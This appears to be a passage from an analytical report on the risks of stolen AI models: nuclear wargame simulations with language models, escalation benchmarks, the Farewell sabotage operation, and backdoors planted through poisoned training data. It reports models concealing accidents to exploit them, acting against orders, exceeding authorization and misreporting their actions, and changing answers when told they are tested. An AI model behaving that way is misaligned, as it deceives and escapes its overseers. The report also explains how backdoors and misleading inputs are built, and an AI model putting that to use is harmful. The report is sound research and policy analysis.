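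The thief might also use the model to advise operators in its own refineries. Most of the 2025 advice would work equally well for stolen and purchased models, but some of it depends on a supplier.

| Advice from CISA and its partners | State with a purchased model | State with a stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Test away from the working plant | Can do this | Can do this |
| Return to conventional control if the model performs badly | Can do this | Can do this |
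| Have the supplier report signs that the model gives improper advice | Can put this in the contract | Has no supplier |
| Teach staff how the model works and fails | Can use the supplier's documents | Has to find out for itself, and may keep the model's origin from the staff |

Having no supplier matters most after the first few months, when the plant has changed. The thief could compensate by testing the model often against records from its own plant.

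The agencies also advise operators to log a model's inputs and outputs under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of people and other machines. A state that wants to hide the theft can log the model under an invented name. Its engineers would then have a log to examine after an unexplained shutdown, unlike the laboratory in California that received processors with empty memories.

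## Simulated nuclear crises: how an accident escalates

After the first shutdown at Petro Rabigh, people mistook an attack for an ordinary fault. A state in a crisis might well make the opposite mistake and treat an accident as an attack. This could cause inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe through acts that no government meant as escalation. Researchers can't stage a real crisis to study this, so they have begun having language models play the leaders of rival states.

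### Payne's nuclear game

The most detailed simulation of accidents is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Pairs of models drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had a much larger army but only 347 warheads. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

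The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, described in words, which ran from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. Ten of the actions involved nuclear weapons, some only as a threat. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

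The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

Payne added accidents to represent miscommunication, unauthorized action and technical failure. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, there was a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The program told the model that the change was an accident but showed its opponent only the harsher action. The model could explain the accident in a public statement or say nothing about it.

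### 46 accidents and no explanations

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games (86 percent), on 46 turns in total. That share mostly reflects the rules. Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions followed by another turn, or about 13 per game. If each has a 15 percent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one in a game is 1 − 0.85¹³, or about 88 percent. The 46 accidents amount to roughly one in six of those actions, about the highest rate the rules allowed. The models therefore seem to have rated the risk of miscalculation as high most of the time and chosen nuclear-level actions anyway.

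No model told its opponent that an act had been unintended, although the program had prompted them to consider doing so. Some reasoned that staying silent could help them. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Gemini, playing against a copy of itself, planned to use its new reputation as a madman to keep its territory.

Models took their opponents' accidents as evidence of character. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 concluded that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". After another, Gemini concluded that Claude was willing to break international norms to avoid looking weak. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances, which people also show in real crises. He supports his claim about the models with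 quotations and does not count how often a model considered that an act might have been an accident.

The worst accidents ended the game immediately, leaving no time for an explanation. In one game, GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini on turn 19 of 20. It announced and chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule moved this up three rungs to an attack on the capital and population centers, and the game ended on that turn. In another game, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and the program moved it up one rung, with the same result. Payne says in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he makes clear in the main text that accidents caused it both times. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

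### What the rules rewarded

Payne's rules made silence a sensible choice. Territory was zero-sum, so whatever one side gained, the other lost, and an honest explanation could do little to benefit both. In real crises, however, both governments usually want to avoid a nuclear war. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz, two researchers at an American national laboratory, argue that arms control rests on this shared interest. Adversaries can agree on limits because war is not a zero-sum game.

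The rules also help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. A model that conceded would have lost territory whenever its opponent chose a higher action. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

The game probably also encouraged models to see accidents as deliberate. It gave each model a list of the times its opponent's actions had differed most from what the opponent announced, under a heading that called them past deceptions. A large accident would have appeared there with nothing to distinguish it from a lie, and entries stayed on the list for ten turns or more.

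Models also often had good reason to suspect that an opponent's escalation was intentional. Payne's figures imply that models went well beyond what they had announced in roughly 100 of about 650 decisions, more than twice the number of accidents. A model that saw its opponent do this should still have allowed for an accident, especially if it had already had one itself.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. The three models he tested are now well behind the best available. The study supports the narrower conclusion that models with private knowledge of an accident may try to exploit it when the rules reward doing so.

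### When a model answers a single question

Researchers found escalation in simpler simulations two years earlier. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented countries, while another model worked out the consequences. According to Fujimoto and Benz, every model escalated at first, and in some runs the escalation was sudden and hard to predict. The models chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but in rare cases most of them chose violence or nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, and simulated agents carried out nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders.

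A larger test, published in August 2026, found less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis, and varied which real state the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional or nuclear threat, or conventional or nuclear force. They chose nuclear force in fewer than 2 percent of responses but threatened it far more often. Nuclear threats and nuclear force together made up 8 percent of responses for ERNIE and 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

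GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's games with deadlines, but almost never in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. It had the same training in both studies, so the difference must come mainly from the setting. Payne put the model in a contest it could lose, with a deadline and a long ladder of nuclear options, while Jensen and colleagues asked it for one recommendation, with nothing to win. Neither setting is much like a real command post, and it is hard to say which is closer.

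The benchmark's consistency figures matter more for accidents. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek's model was the least consistent, mixing nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations on 42 percent of questions. Part of this inconsistency is deliberate, because the researchers used a setting that adds randomness and shuffled the order of the options each time. But an officer who asked such a model for advice once would not know that a second try might have produced a different answer.

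The models' answers also depended on which state they were advising. Averaged over all eight models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of responses for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this could reflect real differences in strategy. Someone who stole a model developed in another country would still want to check how it advised their own side.

### Tests that change the answer

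The results of these simulations may also depend on whether a model treats the scenario as a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play the leader of a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" to measure its effect.

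Average willingness fell from about 21 to about 7, and fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 27 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. This change happened mostly because success and domestic support had less effect on the answers. There was only weak evidence that civilian deaths had more.

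Chupilkin does not claim that any model was trying to deceive him. The sentence is also much blunter than the hints a model would normally get, and the scenarios had no operational detail. Still, if a thief's engineers tell a stolen model that they are checking its values, they may get a calm answer and conclude that the model is safe to use in a crisis.

The effect on Payne's games is unclear. His published scenarios do not mention alignment testing, so they may show the models behaving with less restraint. But a model that recognizes a war game may play to win, much as people do, and be more aggressive than it would be with real missiles.

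Few studies compare models with people. Payne had no human players. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers either, and explain that experts disagree so much that a wide range of experts would have been needed. The main comparison is Lamparth and colleagues' 2024 study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China, which did not include nuclear options. Payne writes that it found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts, while Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that models can be. None of these studies had people explain an accident to an opponent.

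Payne mentions the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a case where it was critical to distinguish accidents from deliberate acts. During that crisis, an American spy plane strayed over Soviet territory, and President Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to say that the pilot had made a navigational error and to express regret. The crisis was already ending by then, so it is hard to tell how much the letter helped. No model in Payne's games sent a similar message.

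### Why a stolen model might make an accident harder to explain

Suppose that the thief's cyber agent, sent to copy documents, disables a power company in the victim's country during a tense dispute. The argument that theft makes this more dangerous has four steps:

- The thief may not know what caused the accident.
- The thief cannot explain the accident without admitting the theft.
- The victim is inclined to see an unexplained harmful act as intended.
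- Victims retaliate more readily against acts that seem intended, so an accident with a stolen model is harder to defuse.

The claim about the cause is plausible, since the thief cannot ask the developer why the model went wrong, and running it again might give a different answer, as it often did in the benchmark. But the thief can say that it gave no such order without knowing the cause. OpenAI, for example, called Hugging Face well before it could explain what its agents had been doing.

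But a government can only disavow an attack it knows about, and it may find out late, as OpenAI did. A foreign ministry might honestly tell the victim that its country's forces had nothing to do with the attack on the power company, because the cyber team had not yet read the agent's records. If the victim later traced the attack to that team, the denial would look like a lie.

The claim about admitting the theft is too strong. The thief could say that its software had malfunctioned without revealing whose model it used, since many states have AI systems that they built or bought legally. A state whose own secret hacking tool went wrong would also hesitate to describe it, so secrecy isn't limited to stolen models.

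A vague explanation is weak evidence that a blackout was an accident. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it was. A state that had a real accident would claim one 90 percent of the time, and a state that attacked on purpose would claim one 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, hearing the claim raises the chance of an accident only to about 22 percent. If the state that stole the AI model also hands over the agent's detailed logs, which it could do 90 percent of the time after a real accident but could fake only 5 percent of the time after an attack, the chance rises to about 82 percent.

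These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the thief's main difficulty is proving the incident was an accident. The records that would convince the victim might also let the developer recognize its model. The thief could remove the identifying details, but heavily edited records would be less convincing.

The evidence that victims see accidents as deliberate is weaker. Payne's games support the claim, but their design encouraged suspicion. The accidents in the earlier sections did not lead to wars. The United States issued its indictment for the Triton attack more than four years after the shutdowns, and nobody has reported a military response. But none of those cases happened at the height of a military crisis. The near-boarding of a Chinese ship by the United States in 2026 shows how quickly a mistake can put aircraft in the air during a war.

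The victim might be unusually willing to believe in an accident if it knows that the agent ran on a model stolen from one of its own companies. The company can run the same model under similar conditions to see whether it does the same thing, and it may already have records of the fault from its own tests. Confessing to the theft would therefore anger the victim but also make the accident easier to believe.

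Whether the thief confesses depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance of retaliation if the thief keeps quiet, q the chance if it confesses, L the cost of retaliation and T the cost of admitting the theft. Confessing is worthwhile when

(p − q) × L > T.

Suppose that the thief's loss from retaliation, L, is 100 and its loss from admitting the theft, T, is 10. If a minor incident carries a 5 percent chance of retaliation and a confession would cut it to 2 percent, confessing reduces the thief's expected loss from retaliation by 3 but adds a loss of 10, so the thief keeps quiet. If a serious incident carries a 40 percent chance and a confession would cut it to 10 percent, the reduction is 30, so the thief confesses. On these assumptions, the theft prevents an explanation mostly for smaller incidents, where each silence does little harm but may leave the victim more suspicious the next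 time. The calculation also assumes that the thief weighs the odds clearly, which is a lot to expect of officials handling a crisis in the middle of the night.

The argument best supports the limited conclusion that theft makes it harder to prove an act was an accident. This matters most when the victim already suspects the thief and has little time to decide how to respond. When events move slowly, or the victim never traces the act to the thief, the thief has little reason to explain anything.

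### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to make it easier to exchange warnings about AI. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese government confirmed the agreement the next day but wrote "AI incidents". Neither government defined "incident" in its sentence on the channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

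The channel was still unfinished seven weeks later. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech reported on 11 November that the dialogue was established and that the two countries were setting up a direct line so either side could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. By late November neither government appeared to have announced that the line was working.

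Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Even a written rule would have limits, since people were involved in both Patriot shootdowns.

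With a working line, a government could still say within minutes that it had not ordered an act, and the other side would know whom to call. A thief would have to give up more to send a more convincing message.

| Message | What it would reveal | How the other side could check it |
|---|---|---|
| We did not order this | That the state knows something went wrong | Hardly at all |
| Our software malfunctioned and we have stopped it | That the state uses AI in such operations | By seeing whether the activity stops |
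| Here are the agent's records | Possibly which model it was | By comparing them with its own records |
| The agent ran on a model we took from you | The theft | By having the developer run the model |

The agreement doesn't clearly cover a stolen model. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the alert line would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. If a Chinese military unit had a serious incident with a stolen American model, China would have to report the model as its own or decide that the rule did not apply. The line also connects only two countries, so it would not help if the thief were Russia or North Korea.

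Even when a model is held legally, governments may not have information about an accident to send each other. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Spanish version of an October 2026 commentary, Lee and Hedlin point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. China has broader powers over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. A secret military program would probably share even less with the officials who answer the phone, so Chinese officials might first learn of a stolen model's accident from the Americans.

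Checking such messages is also harder than in nuclear arms control. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a Soviet missile banned by treaty from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Nobody has a comparable measurement to show that a model malfunctioned. The closest option is to run the model again, which requires having the same model and nearly the same conditions.

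The victim could use the line too. If the United States learned that another state was running a stolen model with a known fault, it could warn the thief before an accident. That would protect people in both countries but also help the thief improve its weapon, so an American official might prefer to leave the fault in place. Governments have made that choice before with technology they knew an adversary was stealing, and at least once reportedly added the fault themselves.

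### The stolen model in a crisis

The simulations apply only partly to stolen models. Payne's models made decisions for whole states, while a thief would more likely use a model to summarize reports, flag radar tracks or run a cyber operation. Officers would still decide what to tell the other side. But a leader who asked a model how to handle an accident might be advised to do what Payne's models did, which was to say nothing and exploit the other side's uncertainty.

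The thief could prepare for this before an accident. It could name an official with the authority to say that an act was unintended, and require the cyber team to report any harm outside its mandate to that official within an hour. It could also keep a separate record of the agent's actions, such as commands and times, without the model's own writing. The victim could compare that record with its own and would learn less about the model than it would from the full logs.

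All of this would require the cyber team to tell officials outside the program that the agent exists. A government anxious to hide the theft would want as few officials as possible to know, and the one who answers the victim's call might not have been told.

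## The Farewell operation: when the victim makes stolen technology fail

A government that knows of a fault in technology its rival has stolen can warn the rival, stay silent or exploit the fault. In the early 1980s the United States supplied the faults itself. A KGB officer had revealed what Soviet spies were trying to steal, and the CIA arranged for the spies to get versions that would break down. Any breakdowns would be induced failures rather than accidents. There is good evidence for the operation, but much less for its most famous supposed result, a huge gas explosion in Siberia.

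### The KGB's shopping list

*Duping the Soviets*, a 1996 article in a CIA journal, is an insider's account by Gus Weiss, who worked for the U.S. National Security Council. In 1970 the KGB set up a unit called Directorate T to collect Western technology. Its operating arm, Line X, placed officers in Soviet delegations to the United States. About a third of one 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A Soviet visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

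Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel and engineer, evaluated what Line X brought back. He photographed 4,000 documents for French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers. They also showed what Line X still wanted, and that it had obtained two thirds to three quarters of what it had been looking for.

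In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the CIA's director, that the United States let Line X have the products on its list, altered so that they "would appear genuine but would later fail". The usual response would have been to expel the spies. Weiss thought the plan would work even if the KGB found out, because Soviet engineers would then distrust everything Line X had collected, including the genuine items.

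According to Weiss, altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defense. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson 2024), a review for an association of former intelligence officers, reports that the chips were designed to pass Soviet quality tests before failing. The CIA later told allied governments about Line X, and roughly 200 Soviet officers and their sources were expelled or exposed.

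Weiss was praising his own idea, and he gives no figures for the damage. He describes Soviet quality control as poor and plants as badly organized, so it would be hard to tell how many breakdowns the CIA caused. He writes that the Soviets never detected the program, but Oleson reports that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, told the KGB that the Americans might be feeding it false data on the space shuttle.

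### Did altered software blow up a pipeline?

The story of the explosion comes mainly from Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who served with Weiss on the National Security Council staff. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* summarizes his 2004 memoir. Reed claimed that the CIA had secretly supplied the Soviets with altered software for controlling a Siberian gas pipeline. In his account, the software worked normally for a while, then changed the pump speeds and valve settings until the pressure far exceeded what the pipe could bear. Reed called the result the largest non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space. He said the CIA had allowed him to publish the details.

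The columnist William Safire also presented the explosion as fact in the Taipei Times (2004). But Safire had worked down the hall from Weiss in the Nixon administration, so he and Reed may both have got the story from Weiss, who died in November 2003, before either account came out. Weiss's own article mentions the flawed turbines but not altered pipeline software or an explosion, though he may not have been free to write about them in 1996.

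Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the region in 1982, called Reed's account "rubbish" in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He thought Reed meant an explosion near Tobolsk in April 1982. A government commission had blamed the builders for not weighting the pipe down in the marsh or adding a bend to absorb expansion and contraction. The pipe rose out of the ground and expanded on a warm day, then shrank and snapped in the cold of the night. The fire spread to a second pipeline 12 meters away. Nobody was hurt, and workers repaired the damage in a day. Pchelintsev knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year.

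Pchelintsev, a former KGB officer, has an obvious reason to deny that the CIA fooled his service, but Reed's own timetable supports him on one point. Oleson quotes Reed as saying that the software ran for four or five months before it failed. To cause an explosion in April 1982, it would have had to be running by December 1981, a month before Weiss proposed the operation. Reed put the explosion in the summer, which would have left the CIA very little time to alter the software and get it installed. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) dates the explosion to the end of October, which would have left more time.

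Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, an American group that works to declassify government records, had found no primary source or US government document on the explosion. Oleson treats the explosion as real in his main text, but in a footnote he quotes the political scientist Thomas Rid, who found no media reports from 1982 confirming it. Rid pointed out that other Soviet pipeline accidents of the early 1980s were reported, which makes secrecy a weaker explanation for the lack of reports. A review of Rid's book in Inside Story adds that, according to technology experts, sabotage code would have been almost impossible to hide in the simple software of the time.

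Reed's explosion therefore probably did not happen as he described it, but the evidence for the wider operation does not depend on his story. The method also seems to have been used after the Cold War. Oleson cites an account in which the CIA infiltrated the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan around 2000 and put doctored parts among components bound for Iran and Libya.

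### What a developer knows about a stolen copy

The CIA knew what Line X wanted and could alter the goods before they arrived. A company that loses its model's weights usually has neither advantage, because the thief chooses what to take and gets unaltered weights. But unlike the CIA, the company has an identical copy of what the thief is using, and can study it for as long as it likes without the thief noticing.

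Part of what the victim knows is in its testing records. OpenAI, for example, knew that GPT-6.1 Astra tended to exceed its authorization and to misreport what it had done. Developers publish some of their findings, and a thief can read those too, so the victim's advantage is what it hasn't published. It has probably held back the most about models it never released. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that a foreign power trying to reach the leading edge would want exactly these models. But if a thief takes a model before its developer has finished testing it, neither side knows much about it.

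Such records may be more useful for predicting a failure than for causing one. A government that knew a stolen model often exceeded its instructions could warn its ministries to expect careless intrusions, but it could not choose when the model would exceed them or whom it would harm.

The developer can also use its own copy of the model to find misleading inputs, which cause the model to make a particular mistake. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small changes to a picture can make an image-recognition program confidently wrong, and that these changes are easiest to find with access to the program itself. Large models have similar weaknesses. Commands hidden in pictures fooled them in the Nanjing experiment, and slowly drifting GPS signals fooled them in Anthropic's drone tests.

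An input that misleads a model in a laboratory may fail in the field, where a camera sees a vehicle through dust and from changing angles, and a second sensor may contradict the first. An input that misleads the developer's copy also may not mislead the thief's copy after fine-tuning. If a model gives different answers to the same question, as the models in the nuclear benchmark often did, a misleading input would work only some of the time.

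### Behavior planted during training

Anyone who can influence a model's training data, including its developer, can also plant a behavior that appears only under a chosen condition. Researchers call this a backdoor and the condition its trigger. The closest parallel to the altered chips comes from the research on "sleeper agents" that Delaney and Acharya describe, in which researchers showed in 2024 that a model could pass all of its safety tests and still misbehave when a specific condition arose.

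In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much poisoned training data this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach a model to write gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

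The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the training data for the model with 13 billion weights. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which would have been 260 million tokens for this model. Under that assumption, poisoning became harder as models grew, but a constant number of documents is easier to hide in a larger collection.

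The largest model in the study has 13 billion weights, the same as the Llama model behind ChatBIT but far fewer than frontier models. Writing gibberish is also much simpler than misjudging one type of aircraft, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviors need more data. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers give a model before release, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

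The study is mainly about outsiders who slip poisoned documents into someone else's training data. A developer training its own model would not need to keep the number of poisoned documents small, so the finding matters more when a third party has planted such documents on the public web. A thief could then inherit a backdoor that even the developer does not know about.

Distillation resembles the Farewell operation more closely than the theft of weights does, because the copier trains on whatever answers the developer's servers send. A developer that suspected an account of distillation could send it subtly wrong answers, but it might send them to an innocent customer by mistake.

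| What the victim has | How the thief might counter it | Who else is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Records of failures in testing | Run similar tests | Everyone using the same model, until the developer corrects it |
| Misleading inputs, found on an identical copy | Train the model further, or check it against a different one | Everyone using the same model, and possibly users of similar ones |
| Behavior planted in training | Train the model further, which may remove only part of it | Every customer, unless the developer planted it only in a decoy copy |

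### Reaching the thief's system

One objection is that the victim has no access to the stolen model. The developer cannot send instructions to a copy in a military network, and no counterpart to the Line X officers collects updates from the developer.

This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a thief would use the model in posts that take in material from the victim. The intelligence desk reads the victim's newspapers and intercepts its radio messages. The air-defense post tracks the victim's aircraft. The cyber agent works inside the ministry's network, where the ministry decides what the agent can read.

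Finding out which model is running where would be harder. The CIA learned from Vetrov what the Soviets were collecting. Without such a source, the victim would have to infer the model from its behavior, and a failed attempt could alert the thief. To make the stolen model fail, the victim has to know about the theft, know where the model is in use, have a flaw that still works on the thief's version, and get the right input to it. If each of these had an independent 50 percent chance, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. A well-placed spy would make success much more likely.

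### Could the thief find the flaw first?

A thief has the same weights as the victim and can search them for the same flaws. Suppose K inputs reliably mislead the model, and the thief finds and fixes t of them at random. An input the victim has found then still works with probability 1 − t/K. If the model has 20 such inputs and the thief fixes 15, the probability is 25 percent. If it has 10,000 and the thief fixes 100, the probability is 99 percent.

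The outcome therefore depends mainly on how many weaknesses a model has, which nobody knows. The formula also assumes that the two sides search independently, but they would probably use similar methods and find the easiest flaws first, which would favor the thief. Correcting one flaw may also correct others like it.

Behavior planted in training is harder to find. When Souly and colleagues tested their poisoned models on inputs without the trigger, or with a similar phrase, the models mostly behaved normally. A thief who tested such a model on ordinary inputs would probably see nothing wrong.

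The thief could try to remove the flaw without finding it, by training the model further. Souly and colleagues tested this with another backdoor, which made a model with about 7 billion weights switch from English to German. The backdoor worked almost every time at first, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. How it weakened depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed in, and one backdoor that faded faster than another at first was stronger by the end. A thief could not rely on a fixed amount of training to remove a backdoor, and could not easily check whether it was gone without the trigger.

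The thief might do better to treat the stolen model as unreliable and check its output against a system from another source, such as an older rule-based program or another developer's model, which is less likely to have the same planted behavior. The Patriot crews lacked such an independent second check.

### Flaws that the victim shares

The developer's customers and its own government may be using the same model as the thief. Any misleading input the victim keeps secret to use against the thief later would then also work against its own side. The thief can search the stolen weights for such inputs and use them against the victim.

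The victim can correct its own version while the thief's stays as it was. Unless newer models share the weakness, the flaw gradually becomes a problem only for the thief. But an official who wants to preserve the flaw may be reluctant to let the company correct it, in case the thief notices the correction and works out what it was for. Intelligence agencies already face this choice with ordinary software. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept a Windows flaw for its own use until the flaw leaked, and it then helped NotPetya spread in 2017.

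A planted behavior would be riskier in the version that customers use, since someone else might discover the trigger. The developer could instead plant it only in a decoy copy and let the thief steal that, much as the CIA did. But the decoy would have to be good enough to convince the thief's engineers, so they would have a capable model if the planted behavior didn't work. Soviet space engineers, by contrast, got a shuttle design that NASA had already rejected.

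### Sabotage as deterrence

Secret flaws might also protect a model by making theft less attractive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a related argument about rival AI projects in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that any state that seeks dominance through AI will provoke its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this threat will deter states from trying. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

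Their example escalation ladder begins with spying, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model's weights or training data, or hackers quietly degrade its training. Overt cyberattacks on data centers come next, then physical attacks and finally wider hostilities. The theft of weights is on the same rung as covert sabotage, so a state that sabotaged a stolen model could claim to be responding in kind.

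Hendrycks and colleagues, however, want to stop a rival's project before it produces a dangerous model. A thief already has the model and may be running copies in many places, so destroying a data center would not remove them all.

Deterrence also conflicts with secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. But a thief who learned about a particular flaw could correct it. The Farewell operation suggests a way around this conflict, because Weiss expected general suspicion to cause much of the damage. A government could announce that some models contain planted faults without identifying the faults.

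A thief who took this seriously would weigh the risk for each use. Let s be the chance that the copy is sabotaged, V the value of using it if it is sound, and D the damage if it is not. Using it is worthwhile when

(1 − s) × V > s × D,

or when s is below V ÷ (V + D). Suppose V is 10 in every case. At the intelligence desk, where analysts can check the summaries, D might be 5, and the thief should accept a risk of up to 67 percent. In an air-defense post D might be 490, and a risk above 2 percent should rule the model out. On these invented numbers, suspicion would keep the stolen model away from the weapons but not from the paperwork, which would also prevent some of the worst accidents.

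Lawful customers can reason the same way. An allied government that heard about planted faults might refuse to use an American model in its air defenses, where it most needs to trust the model, even though it could demand inspections that a thief cannot.

Two other papers question how stable a system of mutual sabotage would be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes model poisoning among the possible escalation steps and concludes that stability would require each side to see what the other is doing and to be able to sabotage it. A victim that doesn't know where its stolen model is running doesn't meet the first condition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a case in which states learn to protect their AI projects from hacking and covert sabotage. Only the threat of a missile attack would remain, and the paper regards that situation as dangerously unstable.

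### When an induced failure harms other people

If Reed's story is true, the pipeline did not fail the way the Americans had planned. Oleson quotes him as saying they expected it to "spring leaks all the way from Siberia to Germany". Instead, the welds blew apart. Like the Triton attackers, people who alter control software from far away do not know how the plant will respond.

Matt Bivens, a former editor of The Moscow Times, took Reed's story at face value and criticized the operation in a column for the paper, *Farewell Dossier*. He saw a "ghoulish indifference" to whether the explosion killed anyone, and asked whether anybody had considered that Moscow might take it for a nuclear attack. According to Reed, the command responsible for North American air defense itself feared a missile launch or a small nuclear detonation until Weiss told his colleagues not to worry.

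The operation may also have harmed an ally. Oleson reports that the French, whose spy had made the operation possible, were upset by its recklessness and that the lost gas hurt their economy. The claim of economic harm too depends on the explosion having interrupted gas deliveries to the West, which Pchelintsev denied.

The risk to others depends on how the stolen system fails. The gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would be fairly safe in a command post, because an officer would notice it at once and could switch the model off. A model that confidently labels the wrong aircraft as hostile could lead a crew to kill hundreds of people, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did in 1988 even though its system was working. But an obvious failure would prompt the thief to fix or replace the model, so a government that wants the flaw to last has a reason to prefer a subtle one. The CIA's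 chips had this advantage too, because they passed inspection and failed later.

A victim could limit itself to failures that make a weapon stop. This would be the most defensible use, since it would protect the victim's pilots without endangering anyone else's. The victim would still need to be confident that the thief's version would stop and not do something else. The thief may have fine-tuned the model, connected it to other software or given it a different job, and the victim cannot test the effects of these changes.

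### The stolen model with a flaw its developer knows

Suppose the developer discovers that the model in the thief's air-defense post sometimes mistakes airliners for military aircraft when part of their identification data is missing. The developer's government could warn the thief, keep quiet, or, during a war, try to trigger the mistake to confuse the battery. Triggering it in peacetime would be very hard to justify. Keeping quiet would be tempting because officials would not have to do anything.

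Keeping quiet does not fit neatly into the usual categories. If the weapon shot down an airliner, the thief's side would regard it as an accident, since its officers did not intend it and nobody triggered the failure. But people in the victim's country would have known it could happen. The victim's government might feel little responsibility for a weapon it never agreed to supply, although the passengers could come from anywhere, including its own country.

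Unlike the British inquiry into the Tornado, the thief's investigators would have to consider whether the developer had planted the error or an enemy had triggered it. They probably could not rule out either from their own logs, and in a crisis they might blame the developer for an ordinary mistake. The developer could help settle the question with its own copy, but its government would then have to explain why it had not warned anyone.

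## Would the thief's own models be safer?

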